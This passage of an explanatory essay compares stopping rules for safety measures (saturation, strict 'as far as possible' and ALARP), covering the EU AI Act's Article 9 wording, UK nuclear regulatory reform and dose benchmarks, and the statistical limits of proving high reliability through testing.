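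The benefit-risk ratio wouldn't show this if the maker calculated it only for patients who receive the implant, since for them the seal is a pure gain. ISO's guidance does cover the problem. In the passage Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote, a measure is economically impracticable if it would make the device too expensive "and therefore unavailable".

### Five measures under three rules

At the example site, measures A to D cost £260,000 and reduce the expected deaths from 0.4 to 0.008. A fifth measure, E, perhaps a warning sign, would cost £500. With A, B and C in place, it would reduce expected deaths by 0.0005, which is worth £1,000 at the usual £2 million per death.

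Three operators follow different rules. The first adopts every measure that improves safety, as in the strict reading of "as far as possible". The second uses a looser saturation rule and skips any measure that removes less than 1% of the original risk (0.004 expected deaths). The third follows ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10.

| Measure | Cost | Expected deaths removed | Share of original risk | Strict rule | 1% rule | ALARP |
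|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £50,000 | 0.36 | 90% | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| B | £30,000 | 0.02 | 5% | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| C | £80,000 | 0.01 | 2.5% | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| D | £100,000 | 0.002 | 0.5% | Adopt | Skip | Refuse |
| E | £500 | 0.0005 | 0.125% | Adopt | Skip | Adopt |

The strict rule and ALARP give different answers for D. D would remove a fifth of the remaining risk, so the site isn't saturated, but D costs 25 times what that reduction is worth. Spending the same £100,000 on 200 measures like E at other sites would reduce expected deaths by 0.1 instead of 0.002.

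The 1% rule and ALARP give different answers for measure E. The operator using the 1% rule skips it because its effect is small, but its benefit is twice its cost, so even plain cost-benefit analysis would require it.

The 1% rule and ALARP gave the same answer on the original four measures only because of their prices. If C had cost £800,000, the operator using the 1% rule would still have bought it, but the ALARP limit for C is £200,000, ten times the £20,000 of harm it removes.

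ALARP doesn't require a measure that removes almost no risk unless the measure is almost free. With a factor of 10, an operator can be required to pay up to £10,000 for E. For a measure with a thousandth of E's effect, the limit is £10, and few measures cost so little once ordering, fitting and inspection are included. An operator whose site really is saturated has therefore nearly always satisfied the cost test too, at least for the measures it has considered. But an operator can satisfy ALARP while measures like D would still reduce the risk somewhat.

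### The price hidden in a threshold

Some people may prefer a saturation rule because it seems to avoid putting a price on a death. Whether it avoids this depends on how they define "little or no further risk".

Suppose a measure costs c pounds and removes Δ expected deaths. With V as the value of preventing a fatality and F as the disproportion factor, an operator following ALARP adopts the measure if

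c ≤ F·V·Δ.

Dividing both sides by c and by F·V gives

Δ/c ≥ 1/(F·V).

The left side is the risk removed per pound, so ALARP itself sets a threshold on that quantity. With a factor of 10 and a value of £2 million, the threshold is one expected death prevented per £20 million.

A saturation rule can also imply a maximum price for averting a death, even if it doesn't mention the value of a life. An operator who stops when the next £10,000 would remove less than 0.001 expected deaths will pay up to £10,000 / 0.001 = £10 million to avert a death. ALARP with a value of £2 million and a factor of 5 leads to the same decisions. In general, an operator who stops when the reduction in expected deaths per pound falls below a threshold t will pay up to £1/t to avert a death.

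A threshold that ignores cost does not imply a consistent value for preventing a death. The operator using the 1% rule adopts C, paying £80,000 to remove 0.01 expected deaths, which makes sense only if preventing a death is worth at least £8 million. The same operator skips E, which would remove 0.0005 expected deaths for £500, and this makes sense only if preventing a death is worth less than £1 million. Spending the money for C on measures like E at other sites would prevent eight times as many deaths.

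The result of the 1% rule also depends on how the operator divides up the work. If a contractor offered to install C in three equal stages, each would cost about £27,000 and remove about 0.0033 expected deaths. Every stage would fall below the threshold of 0.004, so the operator would reject all of C. Ten small measures like E could pass as a package, provided that their effects add up. Splitting C into equal stages doesn't change the risk removed per pound, so the answer under ALARP stays the same.

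A threshold set as a share of the original risk is also least demanding where the danger is greatest. At a site with ten times the original risk, 1% is 0.04 expected deaths, worth £80,000, so the operator could skip a £500 measure that removed £60,000 of harm. HSE, by contrast, requires a larger margin of safety when the risk is high.

A threshold that ignores cost works when every step costs about the same. If each measure cost £20,000, a minimum of 0.004 expected deaths prevented would mean spending up to £5 million per death prevented. This may be why saturation suits the fields where it is an established stopping rule. Each extra interview costs a sociologist about the same, as does each extra hour of fuzzing for a software tester. If computing costs £2 an hour and the testers stop when ten hours reach fewer than five new parts of the program, they value each new part at £4. Safety measures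 vary far more in price. At the example site, the most expensive one costs 200 times as much as the cheapest.

The strict rule, under which any improvement counts, is at least consistent. It puts an infinite price on risk reduction, because the operator buys every reduction whatever it costs. But nobody with a limited budget can follow it everywhere, and spending £100,000 on D may leave no money for 200 measures like E.

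Even someone who accepts this arithmetic could argue for excluding cost from a legal rule. The maker of a device pays for the safety measures while the patient bears the risk, so the maker has a reason to exaggerate the cost and play down the benefit. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recognise that a demanding rule may counteract this commercial bias. British law deals with the same problem through the burden of proof, without excluding cost.

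### Saturated and still too dangerous

Suppose the ten people at the example site are neighbours, and alarms have cut each person's yearly risk of death from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000. More alarms would not lower the risk further, because they all share one power supply. The risk is still 2.5 times HSE's limit for members of the public.

Buying more alarms would fail ALARP as well. Neither rule can show that the remaining risk is low enough, so a regulator needs a separate test for that.

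European medical-device law requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible, but the remaining risk must also be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients. If an implant killed 1 patient in 100 and nobody knew how to make it safer, it could be acceptable for a disease that kills half of those who have it, but hardly for mild back pain. For regulated products with no medical purpose, such as cosmetic fillers, there is no medical benefit to weigh, and the law allows either no risk at all or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection.

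The operator must also still consider other kinds of measure, such as storing the dangerous substance elsewhere, when adding alarms no longer improves safety. The European rules make these measures harder to overlook by ranking the kinds of control. Suppose a hospital pump has a feeding tube that also fits a line into a vein, where liquid food could kill the patient. The maker adds warning labels until another would make no difference, but a differently shaped connector could make the mistake physically impossible. The regulation puts safe design before alarms and warnings, so the maker should have considered the connector first.

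CEN's 2012 annexes went further and gave no credit for information to users. The notified bodies objected that telling a nurse how to avoid a hazard can reduce the risk, though they accepted that merely telling the nurse about a remaining risk does not. This matters for a saturation rule because a maker that can't count labels still has most of the risk to deal with by other means.

### "Technically feasible" in the AI Act

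In April 2021 the Commission used the same phrase in its proposal for the AI Act. For high-risk systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education, the draft required risks to be reduced "as far as possible" through design and development. The wording closely followed the medical-device regulation but left out the clause about the benefit-risk ratio.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino objected that the provider of an AI system could always add "just one more" measure and would not know where to stop. They argued that the phrase only appears to spare engineers difficult judgements about costs and benefits, because it passes those judgements to standards bodies and to whoever defines the state of the art. If the state of the art means what large companies do, it can change for commercial reasons. They gave the example of Google, which planned in early 2023 to "recalibrate" the level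 of AI risk it would accept to avoid falling behind OpenAI.

They suggested ALARP as a compromise, partly because a disproportion factor that rises with the risk would suit AI, where some harms are unlikely but very severe.

The European Parliament instead proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and that the remaining risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Article 9 as adopted in 2024, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires risks to be reduced "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", without the word "reasonably".

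Lawyers disagree about whether this lets a provider weigh cost. Read literally, it is as strict as the phrase it replaced. Measure D, which costs £100,000, would still be technically feasible if it cost £100 million. But the legislators dropped "as far as possible", and other parts of Article 9 suggest a more moderate standard. The Article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and it requires "appropriate and targeted" measures. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had considered Parliament's phrase workable only if other provisions about reasonableness softened it, and the final text contains only some of those provisions.

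Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, takes four possible aims for a regulator from the legal scholar Cary Coglianese: to eliminate all risk, to reduce it to an acceptable level, to reduce it until the costs become unbearable, or to balance the reduction against the cost. Ebers argues that the EU's AI Act is meant to strike a balance but lacks the analysis of risks and benefits that this would need. A technology industry association supported his research, and its members would probably gain from a more lenient reading, but the text of the Act does have the gap he describes. Unlike the medical-device regulation, Article 9 doesn't tell providers to weigh a system's remaining risk against its benefits.

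Coglianese's third aim, which Ebers calls the feasibility approach, differs from both saturation and ALARP. Under it, a rich operator would have to buy D, while a struggling one could refuse. HSE, by contrast, ignores what a duty-holder can afford. The word "technically" in Article 9 suggests that the legislators didn't mean feasibility in this financial sense.

The courts may not settle the question soon. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the duties for high-risk systems now apply only from December 2027.

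## Does ALARP in practice demand reductions that no longer matter?

Critics of British nuclear regulation say that ALARP in practice has the same problem that medical device makers had with "as far as possible", where there was always one more control to add. ALARP should avoid this problem because it takes cost into account.

The fullest version of this complaint comes from a taskforce that the Prime Minister set up in 2025. Fingleton, the economist who led it, reported that November that ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet", pushing risks and radiation doses ever lower even when the benefits are negligible or the costs disproportionate. He said regulators and operators increasingly focus on "as low as" and pay less attention to "reasonably practicable".

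### Filters, a ramp and a £94 million saving

Two of Fingleton's examples concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design that Hitachi GE submitted for assessment in Britain. During the assessment, the designers added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of the radioactive waste building and the fuel-handling area. Fingleton calls the filters expensive, without giving a price, and says they cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

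In the other example, the design put the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, which is standard for boiling water reactors. Some ONR inspectors objected because Sizewell B, a very different reactor, works to a lifting limit of 30 cm. The suggested alternatives included double lifting systems and ramps, one of which needed a structure 230 metres long. Some of the alternatives would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, which Fingleton considers the right answer, but only after a long and costly argument.

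Fingleton's discussion of ALARP gives only one monetary figure. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months on a programme of work by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection in a new building. With a disproportion factor of 10 and £2 million per death prevented, the extra protection would have been worth £94 million only if it was expected to prevent at least 4.7 deaths. Fingleton doesn't say how many it would have prevented, so the example shows that an operator can argue successfully for less protection, but not how much safety was lost.

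Readers can't check the examples, because the taskforce left out the supporting evidence so that people could speak openly. The regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, accepts part of the criticism. It says it knows of cases where industry or regulators interpreted the legal duty in a way that "has led to disproportionate outcomes". Neither the taskforce nor the regulator shows how common such cases are.

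### How a ratchet works

The clearest evidence of a ratchet is in ONR's targets. A 2006 revision of the Safety Assessment Principles, the guide ONR's inspectors now use to judge an operator's safety case, lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although ONR notes that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. In effect, operators who did better than the old targets caused them to be tightened for everyone.

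Good practice can tighten in the same way. If the newest plant has a better filter, inspectors may expect one at the next plant, whose designers then add something else. Copying can be reasonable when one operator has found a cheap way to reduce doses. But the same method may cost more at another plant, so somebody has to check the cost there.

Operators often have little reason to insist on that check. Fingleton found that they add controls because they expect this to be easier than persuading the regulator that the controls are unnecessary. Suppose a filter costs £1 million and prevents £600 of harm, but arguing against it would cost £2 million in delays and consultants' fees. The company saves money by fitting the filter. Much of the nuclear industry also faces little competition, so it can pass the cost on to customers or taxpayers.

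A calculation could settle many of these arguments with little effort, but Fingleton reports that most ALARP assessments in the sector rely on qualitative reasoning. Analysts routinely estimate how much risk a measure removes but seldom compare that reduction with the measure's cost. He wants operators to use cost-benefit analysis more often and regulators to be ready to act on the results.

Too much caution can also do harm. The British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* warns that workers under extreme pressure to comply may become good at passing audits while losing touch with the plant itself. Delay does harm too. Fingleton estimates that one of the reactors at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, though it would prevent far less if it replaced wind power. Burning gas also damages people's health. Regulators can't take these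 harms from delay into account in individual decisions.

### From one in a million to 0.02 millisieverts

Fingleton's main numerical example is ONR's lower benchmark for the dose a member of the public receives from a nuclear site in normal operation.

Radiation dose is measured in sieverts, or in millisieverts (mSv), which are thousandths of a sievert. ONR begins with HSE's figure for a broadly acceptable risk of death, which is one in a million a year. It then assumes that each sievert adds 5% to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer. Dividing one by the other gives

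0.000001 per year ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv, per year.

The average person in Britain receives 135 times as much, about 2.7 mSv a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. The same 5% figure can be used to convert other doses into risks.

| Dose | What it represents | Added risk of dying of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 mSv | ONR's lower benchmark for the public, per year | 1 in 1,000,000 |
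| 0.08 mSv | One transatlantic flight | 1 in 250,000 |
| 0.3 mSv | Highest recommended planning level for one source, per year | 1 in 67,000 |
| 1 mSv | Legal limit for the public, per year | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2.7 mSv | Average British dose, per year | 1 in 7,400 |
| 8.3 mSv | Average dose in Cornwall, where there is more radon gas, per year | 1 in 2,400 |
| 20 mSv | Legal limit for workers, per year | 1 in 1,000 |

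Fingleton concludes that 0.02 mSv is far too strict. Operators in Canada and Japan typically plan for public doses of 0.1 to 0.3 mSv. The World Nuclear Association makes a similar complaint about regulation in general in World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026). It objects to a "double standard" in which regulators control even very small planned doses from human activities, but nobody controls the doses people get from food or flights.

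If every sievert adds the same risk, 0.02 mSv does the same harm to someone in Cornwall as to someone in London. A large natural dose doesn't make a small extra one harmless, just as a dangerous road outside a factory doesn't justify leaving out a guard rail inside it. The comparison with natural radiation does suggest that the money might do more good elsewhere. Cutting one person's radon dose by 2 mSv a year removes as much risk as sparing 100 people 0.02 mSv a year each.

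ONR's benchmarks also vary in strictness between groups. For employees who work with radiation, the lower benchmark is 1 mSv a year, equivalent to 50 times the broadly acceptable risk. Defenders of the benchmarks reply that inspectors use them only to decide when to stop asking questions. Fingleton answers that ONR says they reflect "modern standards and expectations", and that operators and inspectors treat them as targets.

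### Why the benefit never reaches zero

The 5% figure comes from the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) uses in its widely adopted system of radiation protection. "Linear" means that doubling the dose doubles the added risk, and "no-threshold" means that no dose is small enough to be harmless. As a formula,

added risk = 0.05 × dose in sieverts.

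Reducing a dose from 10 mSv to 9 mSv therefore prevents as much harm as reducing it from 1 mSv to zero. Each added filter may prevent less harm than the one before, but the remaining radiation never becomes harmless. Under the strict saturation rule, where any improvement counts, the operator would have to keep adding filters until no radiation escaped.

A cost comparison still gives a stopping point. If the filters on the boiling water reactor reduced someone's dose by a ten-thousandth of the 1 mSv limit for the public, they reduced that person's risk by 1 in 200 million a year. For 1,000 people over 60 years, that prevents 0.0003 deaths, which is worth £600 at £2 million per death. Counting cancer deaths twice, as HSE does, and applying a factor of 10 raises the limit on spending to £12,000. An operator could use these figures to refuse expensive filters without questioning LNT.

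But if a million people were exposed, the same calculation would allow spending of £12 million. Real doses fall with distance, so a million people would be unlikely to all receive the same dose, but the example shows that adding up minute risks under LNT can justify large sums. The ICRP cautions against calculating deaths from very low doses in this way, because the model is so uncertain in that range.

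Critics say the LNT model overstates the danger of small doses. The Health Physics Society, an American association of radiation safety specialists, says that below about 100 mSv the observed effects are "not statistically different from zero", according to Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026). But a study could easily miss an effect as small as LNT predicts, which at 100 mSv is an extra 0.5 percentage points in the risk of dying of cancer. If a quarter of people die of cancer anyway, a study would need about 120,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. For 10 mSv, it would need about 12 million in each group.

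Jack Devanney, a critic of LNT, calls the choice between LNT and a safe threshold a false one in *Reconsidering LNT*. He argues that the body repairs damage over time, so the rate at which a person receives a dose matters as well as the total. Suppose the risk rose with the square of the dose and matched LNT at 100 mSv. There would be some risk at any dose, but 1 mSv would carry only a hundredth of the risk that LNT gives it, and 0.02 mSv a five-thousandth. In a passage Devanney quotes, the American regulator, the NRC, says that a threshold could exist only if repair were totally effective at low doses or a single track of radiation could do no harm. This is an argument against a threshold, but it doesn't show that risk is proportional to dose.

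### "An unjustified gloss"

Fingleton also wants to replace the legal test of whether a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit with a test of what is proportionate. The factors would be the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

The new test would come in through regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act, so it could affect far more than nuclear power. Nail (2025) welcomes this in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*. His employer, the law firm Burges Salmon, had proposed a test to the taskforce that was the same in substance.

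Both Fingleton and Nail rely on a remark by Lord Mance in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). They report that he called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, but what he said was narrower.

Mrs Baker had lost some of her hearing while working in a Nottinghamshire clothing factory, where the noise was between 85 and 90 decibels. An official 1972 code had recommended a limit of 90. The Factories Act 1961 required workplaces to be safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the court had to decide whether employers who followed the code had still broken the Act. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith had said that there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before other considerations could outweigh the case for a precaution. Lord Mance was criticising this statement, which doesn't contain the word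 "gross".

His reasoning still helps Fingleton, because if the statute doesn't support a test of substantial disproportion, it is hard to see how it supports the harder-to-prove test of gross disproportion. But the remark carries limited authority. Lord Mance had already decided that "safe" means safe by the standards of the time, and he said that the Court of Appeal's view of reasonable practicability therefore did "not strictly arise". Fingleton acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether the remark is binding.

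The court also did not endorse it unanimously. The employers won by three judges to two. Lord Saville agreed with Lord Mance and with Lord Dyson, who wrote a separate judgment. Lords Kerr and Clarke dissented and thought the employers could reasonably have provided ear protection. The court's summary of the decision doesn't mention disproportion.

Lord Mance also discussed *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), about a miner killed by a rare kind of roof fall. The House of Lords decided that the owner need not have propped every roof, because the danger was very rare and props would have been expensive, given incomplete protection and created a false sense of security. Lord Keith, one of the judges, doubted that the proportion between risk and sacrifice could decide such cases by itself. This reasoning is closer to Fingleton's list of considerations than to a disproportion factor.

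The UK Supreme Court judgment also quotes Lord Hope, who said in 2008 that the 1974 Act does not contemplate risks that are "trivial or fanciful". An operator could argue that a risk of 1 in 200 million falls into that category, whatever the test for larger risks. This would conflict with ONR's view that the duty applies however small the risk.

### What the extra weight is for

Replacing gross disproportion would do little about the very low doses that Fingleton complains of. He himself says that the sector uses a disproportion factor of 10 at ONR's upper benchmark and 1 at the lower one, which is the same as ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so the change would mainly affect people who face higher risks.

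On the smooth curve for the example site, cutting the factor from 10 to 1 leaves ten times as much expected harm. If the estimates are right, the saving is still worth more than the extra harm in cost-benefit terms. The argument for a factor above 1 is that the estimates are often wrong, and that the company keeps the savings while its workers and neighbours bear the risk.

Uncertainty justifies the extra weight on safety better in some decisions than in others. Nobody can measure the frequency of a reactor accident that has never happened, but engineers can measure routine emissions fairly accurately. The main uncertainty with routine emissions is how much harm small doses do, and if critics of the linear no-threshold (LNT) assumption are right, it already overstates that harm. Multiplying the value of safety by a further factor of 10 would then count the same caution twice.

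Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex reject the case for reform more broadly. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the government's programme "rests on assumption, not evidence", plays down safety risks and never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. The taskforce did take the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. This matters most for its claims about delay, since delaying a reactor does less harm if something else can replace gas sooner. It matters less for the filters, which would be poor value at any reactor if Fingleton's figures are right.

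### The government keeps the words and promises a definition

The UK government responded in March with *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). It promised to carry out the taskforce's recommendations, but took a different approach to the legal test: it would keep the term "grossly disproportionate" and define it in legislation, to make the duty clearer for employers in the nuclear industry. It planned to consult by the summer and finish any changes before the end of the year.

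A definition that set a disproportion factor could help. But if the legislation states only that the cost must greatly exceed the benefit, an operator considering a measure that costs four times its benefit still won't know whether they have to adopt it.

The government also agreed that 0.02 mSv is too cautious, and promised an expert panel, due to report by June 2026, to define broadly acceptable, tolerable and intolerable risks for the nuclear sector. But it ruled out changing LNT, the legal dose limits or HSE's framework. As long as the boundary is one in a million a year and the risk under LNT is 5% per sievert, dividing the first by the second still gives 0.02 mSv. A higher benchmark would mean accepting a calculated risk from nuclear sites above HSE's boundary. At 0.3 mSv, the risk would be 15 in a million a year.

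The government obscured this choice by saying that the present target leads to upgrades with "no health benefits". Under LNT, which it calls the best available tool, the benefits are tiny but not zero. It could have argued consistently that they are too small to justify the cost.

Fingleton had proposed a more direct solution, in which the government would instruct regulators to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. Operators could then normally stop adding measures once they met a fixed target, although he decided against an absolute "safe harbour". The government preferred to rely on the panel first and said it would do more if that failed.

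In the foreword, the Prime Minister suggested a simpler test, under which a decision should not go ahead if it "adds cost and delay with little meaningful benefit". This test would rule out the filters. Taken literally, it could also rule out measure E at the example site, the £500 sign that prevents £1,000 of harm, because the benefit is small, even though it exceeds the cost.

ONR's consultation on its revised Safety Assessment Principles ran from 27 July to 18 September 2026, with the final version due in December (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). Sponsorship of ONR was due to move from the Department for Work and Pensions to the energy department on 1 August (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *ONR publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26*, 2026). Some people may worry about that change because the energy department also wants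 more reactors built. In November the government was still aiming to complete the whole overhaul by the end of 2027 (Bradstock, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, 2026).

### The United States drops a word

American regulators use the principle "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which comes from the ICRP and takes economic and social factors into account. ONR considers it broadly equivalent to ALARP. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which criticised the NRC for minimising "even trivial risks" while ignoring the risks of other kinds of energy. The order told the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits" instead.

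Under a determinate limit, an operator who met the limit would have no duty to reduce doses further. Researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory recommended limits of 50 mSv a year for workers and 5 mSv for the public, which are 2.5 and 5 times the British legal limits. According to LNT, 5 mSv a year adds a 1 in 4,000 risk of dying of cancer, above the 1 in 10,000 that HSE treats as the limit for the public. Anyone who accepts the Idaho limits must either think that LNT exaggerates the risk or tolerate a larger risk than HSE does.

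The NRC's proposal, published on 1 July 2026, would remove the term ALARA from its regulations but keep the LNT model. The NRC accepted that the model has limitations at very low doses but said it had found no suitable alternative. It rejected a determinate limit as "not currently supported by scientific evidence".

Science alone can't settle that last question. A regulator could accept that every dose carries some risk and still decide that reductions below 1 mSv are seldom worth paying for. That would be a judgement about costs and benefits, which wouldn't require evidence of a threshold.

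Reason, a magazine that favours less regulation, accuses the NRC of ignoring the order and says that ALARA has in practice meant "as low as possible". The NRC expects its changes to save the industry $9.53 million a year. That saving may be small because the proposal keeps most of the old demands under another name, as Reason believes, or because ALARA never cost reactor operators as much as its critics claimed.

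## How can anyone tell that the returns have run out?

Every stopping rule depends on an estimate of risk, but engineers can't directly observe whether the chance of a once-in-10,000-years accident has halved. They have to judge from other signs, usually that something has stopped changing.

Safety measures at a hazardous site have reached saturation when adding more of them no longer reduces the risk. People may also stop finding new hazards or stop learning much from tests, but neither of these is saturation. A team that finds no new hazards for a year may still have known hazards whose risk another measure would reduce, and a long run of successful tests doesn't make the equipment any safer.

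### What a clean record shows

Suppose a relief valve opens correctly in n tests. If it fails with probability p each time, independently, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

upper bound on p ≈ 3/n.

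After 300 tests without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that a valve fails less than 1% of the time. For 99% confidence, the engineer needs about 460 tests without a failure.

| Claimed failure probability | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
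| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Testing also has diminishing returns. The first 1,000 tests without a failure bring the 95% bound down to 0.3%. The next 1,000 lower it by 0.15 percentage points, and the 1,000 after that by only 0.05. An engineer could reasonably stop testing at that point because further tests would lower the bound so little, but that doesn't mean the valve is safe.

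At the example site, measure A cuts the yearly probability of an accident to 1 in 10,000. Confirming this from the accident record would take 30,000 years without an accident at one site, or 30 years without one at 1,000 similar sites. The operator must instead test the parts and calculate the risk of the whole, which again raises the problem of causes that disable several parts at once.

Self-driving cars have a similar problem. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) cites an estimate of 100 million miles between fatal crashes in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does at least as well, its maker would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take 30 years to cover that distance.

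A safe car could easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing, one twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe would have about a 75% chance.

### A billion hours without a failure

Civil aircraft makers often have to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the rule above, demonstrating that they meet it would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

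Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Running ten copies at once would reduce the average wait to about 114,000 years, and running 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years. Even then, one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli thought the expense would rarely allow more than ten copies.

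They also considered whether testers could save time by extrapolating. To use a reliability growth model, testers remove each bug they find, fit a line to the falling failure rate, and extend it. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive bugs. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second would need that probability to be about 1 in 360 trillion. According to the fitted line, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

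Faster computers have made it practical to test more modest claims. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) reports a simple test set-up that ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, one core could run the 4.6 million tests for a claim of one in a million in four hours, but a claim of 1 in 360 trillion would take it about 160,000 years.

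Böhme's *STADS* (2018) quotes a conjecture by Hamlet and Voas that anything above 100 million failure-free runs would probably remain "forever untestable". Google's fuzzing service now passes that number every day. But fuzzers choose inputs likely to break a program, so their failure-free runs don't directly show how often it would fail in ordinary use.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) approached the limit from the other direction. They asked how much a clean record should reassure someone who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability. Suppose this person considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean tests, the chance that the next m tests will also be clean is

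(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If m equals n, this is about one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has roughly an even chance of lasting another year. To give a system even odds of surviving a billion hours, an engineer needs either a billion hours of failure-free operation or other strong evidence, such as a proof that the program is correct or a good record with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could make up for so large a shortfall in operating hours.

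According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Statistical predictions can still be useful when they are only part of the case. *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* (Schneidewind, 1997) combines them with risk analysis and stopping rules for the Space Shuttle's flight software, and argues that the predictions could increase trust in the software.

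### What to do when a test fails

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) starts from a real case in which a utility wanted to show that a nuclear reactor's shutdown software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The target was modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup system without software. The utility agreed to test the software on 5,000 realistic simulated demands, slightly more than the 4,603 required for 99% confidence.

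If the software failed, the engineers would have to repair the fault and test again. One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and make it pass the same test. This gives the program no credit for its earlier successes, but it also ignores the failure. A program that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing each time, so a utility that kept repeating the test would eventually get a pass.

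Littlewood and Wright instead calculated how many more failure-free demands the regulator should require, based on when the failure occurred. They started from the same assumption that every failure probability is equally likely, which gives an initial test of 4,602 demands.

| Demand on which the first test fails | Clean demands then required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
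| 4,602 | 2,033 |

An early failure makes the next test longer than the original, but a late failure makes it shorter, which may make a regulator uncomfortable.

They traced this to the target's wording. Being 99% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, perhaps much higher. The target also doesn't show whether the software will work when needed, which is what people care about. They proposed instead requiring a high probability that the software will survive a given number of future demands.

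This is much more demanding. By the formula above, after 4,602 clean demands the software has only an 82% chance of handling the next 1,000 without failing. Raising that to 99% takes about 99,000 clean demands. If the software fails on the last of them, it needs about 99,500 more, so a late failure no longer shortens the test that follows.

Both rules assume that the tests are independent and that no repair introduces a worse fault. If a simulator keeps producing near-copies of the same emergency, 5,000 tests may provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a way to check how much confidence is still justified when independence is in doubt. It mentions a target of one failure in 10,000 demands for the protection system at Sizewell B, which requires between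 10,000 and 100,000 test demands even if they are independent.

### Counting what has appeared only once

The rule of 3/n uses only the number of clean tests. Testers usually know more, because they can see which parts of a program each test reached or what kinds of fault it revealed. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses this information to estimate how much remains unseen:

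chance that the next test shows something new ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in n tests. If 1,000 tests have revealed 30 kinds of fault, and 5 of those kinds have appeared only once, the chance that the next test shows a new kind is about 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

This works because any of the 1,000 tests could have come last. Five of them each showed a fault that no other test showed, so a test picked at random to come last would have had a 0.5% chance of showing a new fault. The next test should have about the same chance, provided that the testers choose it in the same way.

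Böhme borrowed this estimate from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. In one survey he cites, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting insects and their relatives from less than half a hectare of rainforest, and found 6,144 species. In software testing, a "species" can be any behaviour a test reveals, such as running a particular branch of the code.

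Suppose a fuzzer has found no vulnerabilities, and Böhme would count an input that exposes one as a new species. The next test is then no more likely to expose a vulnerability than to find a new species. The Good–Turing figure is therefore an estimated upper limit on what he calls residual risk. A certifying body could set a maximum for this figure, so that the decision to stop would no longer depend on the individual tester's experience.

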